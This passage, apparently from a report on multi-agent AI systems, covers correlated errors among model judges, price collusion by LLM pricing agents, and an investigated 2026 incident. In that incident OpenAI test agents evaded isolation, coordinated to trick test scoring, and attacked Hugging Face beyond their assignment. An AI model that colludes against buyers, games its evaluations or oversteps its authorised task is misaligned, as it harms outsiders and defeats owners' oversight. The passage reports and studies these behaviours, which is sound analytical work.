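Adding agents also uses up resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 configurations on six benchmarks and finds that teams combining a central coordinator with direct messages between agents needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. On a fixed budget, each agent had too little capacity left for reasoning once a team grew beyond three or four.

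### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose the manufacturer has two programs check each batch, and each misses 10 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time, so ten out of 1,000 faulty batches pass both checks.

Now suppose half of each checker's misses have a common cause, for instance because both programs misread the same kind of drawing. Of the 1,000 faulty batches, 50 get past both for this reason. Each program also misses 50 of the other 950 independently, so both miss about 950 × (50 ÷ 950)² = 2.6 of those. In total, about 53 faulty batches get through, or 5.3 per cent. The manufacturer was right about each checker's error rate, but about five times as many faulty batches get through as it would expect with independent checkers. Adding more checkers that make the same shared mistakes can't bring the figure below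 5 per cent.

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced 33 per cent. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

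Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern among newer models that judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one set of examples. If three judges with 92 per cent accuracy erred independently, their majority vote would be right 98 per cent of the time, but the actual vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation in the example of the two checkers is lower, at 0.47, so assuming that half the misses are shared is not extreme.

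Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the number is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

These three judges count as 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges made from five smaller open models, each given two kinds of prompt, had an average correlation of about 0.21, so they counted as 3.5 independent judges. The formula describes how much independent information the votes contain but doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be. A mixed group of eleven strong and weak judges counted as 3.8 independent ones, yet its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time on the same examples, less often than the majority of the three strong judges.

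A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model taking part. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models that were wrong usually agreed with one another. Asking the same model several times helps least. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), repeated runs of one model had a median error correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs brought almost no improvement.

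Comparing models in pairs can underestimate how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems (5.2 per cent), whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. Choosing or voting among the models' answers could not have solved those problems. However, 17 problems is a small sample, and a problem that every model gets wrong may have a faulty answer key.

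A second checker is still useful despite these results. In the example with the common cause, it catches 47 of the 100 faults that the first one misses, and it may catch more if it works differently. *Theoria* (2026) compares its structured method for verifying reasoning with two language-model judges that assess a solution as a whole. The three made errors on largely different problems, and accepting only answers on which *Theoria*'s method and one judge agreed raised precision by 4 or 5 percentage points, to 95 or 96 per cent. That rule left more than half of the answers undecided, and only 15 problems produced any errors. Even so, the manufacturer would probably gain more from a program that reads a hardness gauge than from a second model that reads the supplier's certificate.

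### When every buyer makes the same choice

Errors that several firms share can also harm people who have no say in which models the firms use. Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got no interview.

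Part of this gap is harmless, because all the firms were filling the same job and some applicants may have been unsuitable. Even firms that ranked the applicants perfectly would all have interviewed the same quarter and left out the other 75 per cent. The harm falls on qualified people whom every firm rejects for the same mistaken reason. If 20 pump makers choose suppliers with related models, a good workshop that one model misjudges could lose all 20 customers. Each buyer would hardly notice, since it could find another supplier.

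### Sellers that rely on one another

Chains and checkers fail mostly through incompetence. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes such failures from cases in which agents "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals in ways that create problems for the whole system, as when sellers collude.

Suppose two workshops compete for ten pump orders a year, each of which costs 3,000 to fill. Competition brings the price down to 5,000, so each workshop fills five orders and earns 10,000 a year. If their sales agents both charge 7,000, each workshop earns 20,000. One agent could instead charge 6,900 and take all ten orders, but the other would then permanently return to 5,000.

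| What the agent does | Profit in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the price at 7,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Undercuts in year 1 | 39,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 59,000 |

If the agents expect to compete for at least three years, each does better by holding the price, provided the other does too. Each can judge the other correctly, keep its side of the arrangement and benefit its own principal, while the buyers pay 20,000 a year more. The methods that help honest traders also help these two. A good record shows which rival keeps its prices up, a signed message shows who sent an offer, and a long relationship makes cheating costly.

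Programs can learn to collude without anyone telling them to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it by cutting theirs for a while, then gradually raised them again. The programs started with no knowledge of markets and needed a very long period of trial and error to learn this behavior.

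Language models need much less practice to collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), found that pricing agents built on such models quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The researchers traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war. Both studies used simulated markets with few sellers, so they show that collusion is possible but not how common it is in real markets.

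Agents that collude in this way rely on one another, because a high price is profitable only if the rival keeps its price high too. But if each agent checks the other's price in every round and retaliates at once, it isn't supervising any less, so by the usual definition it relies on the other without trusting it. Buyers can take advantage of this if a marketplace collects sealed bids and publishes only the winner, because a losing seller then has a harder time telling whether its rival undercut it deliberately or just had lower costs. The sellers then need to trust each other to keep their prices high, and the marketplace has good reason to make that difficult.

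### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account of the incident by outside investigators who worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

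The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and did not take part.

The agents cooperated well in several respects. They divided up the work, passed on what they had learned when their own runs were ending, and sometimes gathered information for the others knowing they would probably fail their own task as a result. METR noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing. It believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

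Their coordination had limits. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The agents never achieved their main goal during the period METR studied, and METR can't tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted them. The evidence is also limited, because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and says those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

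The agents cooperated, but it is less clear whether they trusted one another. An agent that gives away information helps others without relying on them. Many joined in at once, with no record of the others to judge by. They were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks, so they may have worked together because they had the same inclinations. Some also checked, and hundreds turned to the attack only after a second agent had reproduced the discovery that made it possible.

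Other behaviour looks more like trust. Agents followed one another's requests to hold off and acted on findings they had not tested themselves. When agents began to worry about impersonation, at least 19 of them published keys for signing messages. One agent then considered verifying a signature but acted on the message without doing so. To show that this was trust in the strict sense, an investigator would have to compare how much the agents checked one another with how much they would have checked a stranger, which none of METR's seven questions covered. It is safer to call the incident large-scale cooperation with a good deal of reliance and some apparent trust.

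The choice of word makes little difference for OpenAI and Hugging Face. One company ran all the agents, the setting where an owner has the most control, and the agents still worked together on something it had not authorised. If they had judged one another's reliability even better, the attack might have gone further. Reid and colleagues list a related danger, in which groups of agents acquire abilities that no single agent has and no principal approved.

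### Too little trust also does harm

If owners had their agents trust one another as little as possible, they would prevent some collusion but also stop a great deal of useful work. If suppliers deliver 96 per cent of the time, a manufacturer that refuses 100 pump orders because it won't deal with any supplier's agent gives up an expected 260,000. A hospital that needs a pump also has to wait. Even when agents do deal with one another, excessive checking can waste much of the same gain.

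Distrust can also be dangerous. Suppose a supplier's agent reports that a batch it shipped last week may contain cracked parts. If the buyer's agent dismisses the warning as an attempt to reopen the contract, any cracked parts will go into pumps. The groups that suppressed correct minority answers in the study by Pitre and colleagues would also have done better to rely on the agent that disagreed. In the Hugging Face incident, the other agents would have done less harm if they had believed the agent that called the attack malicious.

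The case against distrust is therefore strong when the task is worth doing and doesn't harm outsiders. It doesn't apply to two sellers that are fixing prices, since their customers are better off when neither seller can count on the other. Before an owner tries to raise or lower the trust between its agents, it needs to know what they are using that trust to do.

### Measuring what principals and outsiders get

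How much agents trust one another and how often they keep their promises to one another are both poor measures of success. When the two workshops' agents begin to collude, each becomes more dependable to the other, but the price of an order rises from 5,000 to 7,000. It would be better to measure the effects on people.

| What to measure | How to measure it in the parts market | Who could do it |
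|---|---|---|
| The principal's gain | Subtract the cost of checking from the profit on all orders, and compare the result with what staff achieved when they placed the orders | The manufacturer |
| Faults that every checker misses | Plant known faults in some batches and count how many pass all the checks | The manufacturer |
| Missed cooperation | Give small orders to randomly chosen suppliers that the agent refused, and count how many deliver | The manufacturer |
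| Overcharging | Compare prices with production costs, and with prices when sellers can't see each other's bids | The marketplace or a competition authority |
| Shared rejection | Combine the buyers' refusals and test the workshops that nobody will hire | The marketplace |
| Damage outside the market | Inspect the river, and give people downstream somewhere to complain | A public authority |

Planting known faults measures how well the checkers catch faults as a group, which can't be worked out from their separate error rates. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes that judges share. But the planted faults must resemble those that occur in practice. If the manufacturer plants only wrong dimensions, it will learn nothing about how the checkers handle soft metal.

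The manufacturer has little reason to measure the harm that falls on others. It may not care about a workshop that all 20 buyers reject, and it couldn't identify one from its own records. The marketplace could combine the buyers' records, but it might earn a commission on each sale and so gain from high prices. A competition authority doesn't gain from high prices, but it would need access to bids and production costs that the sellers prefer to keep secret. The oil in the river won't appear in any of these records unless someone tests the water.
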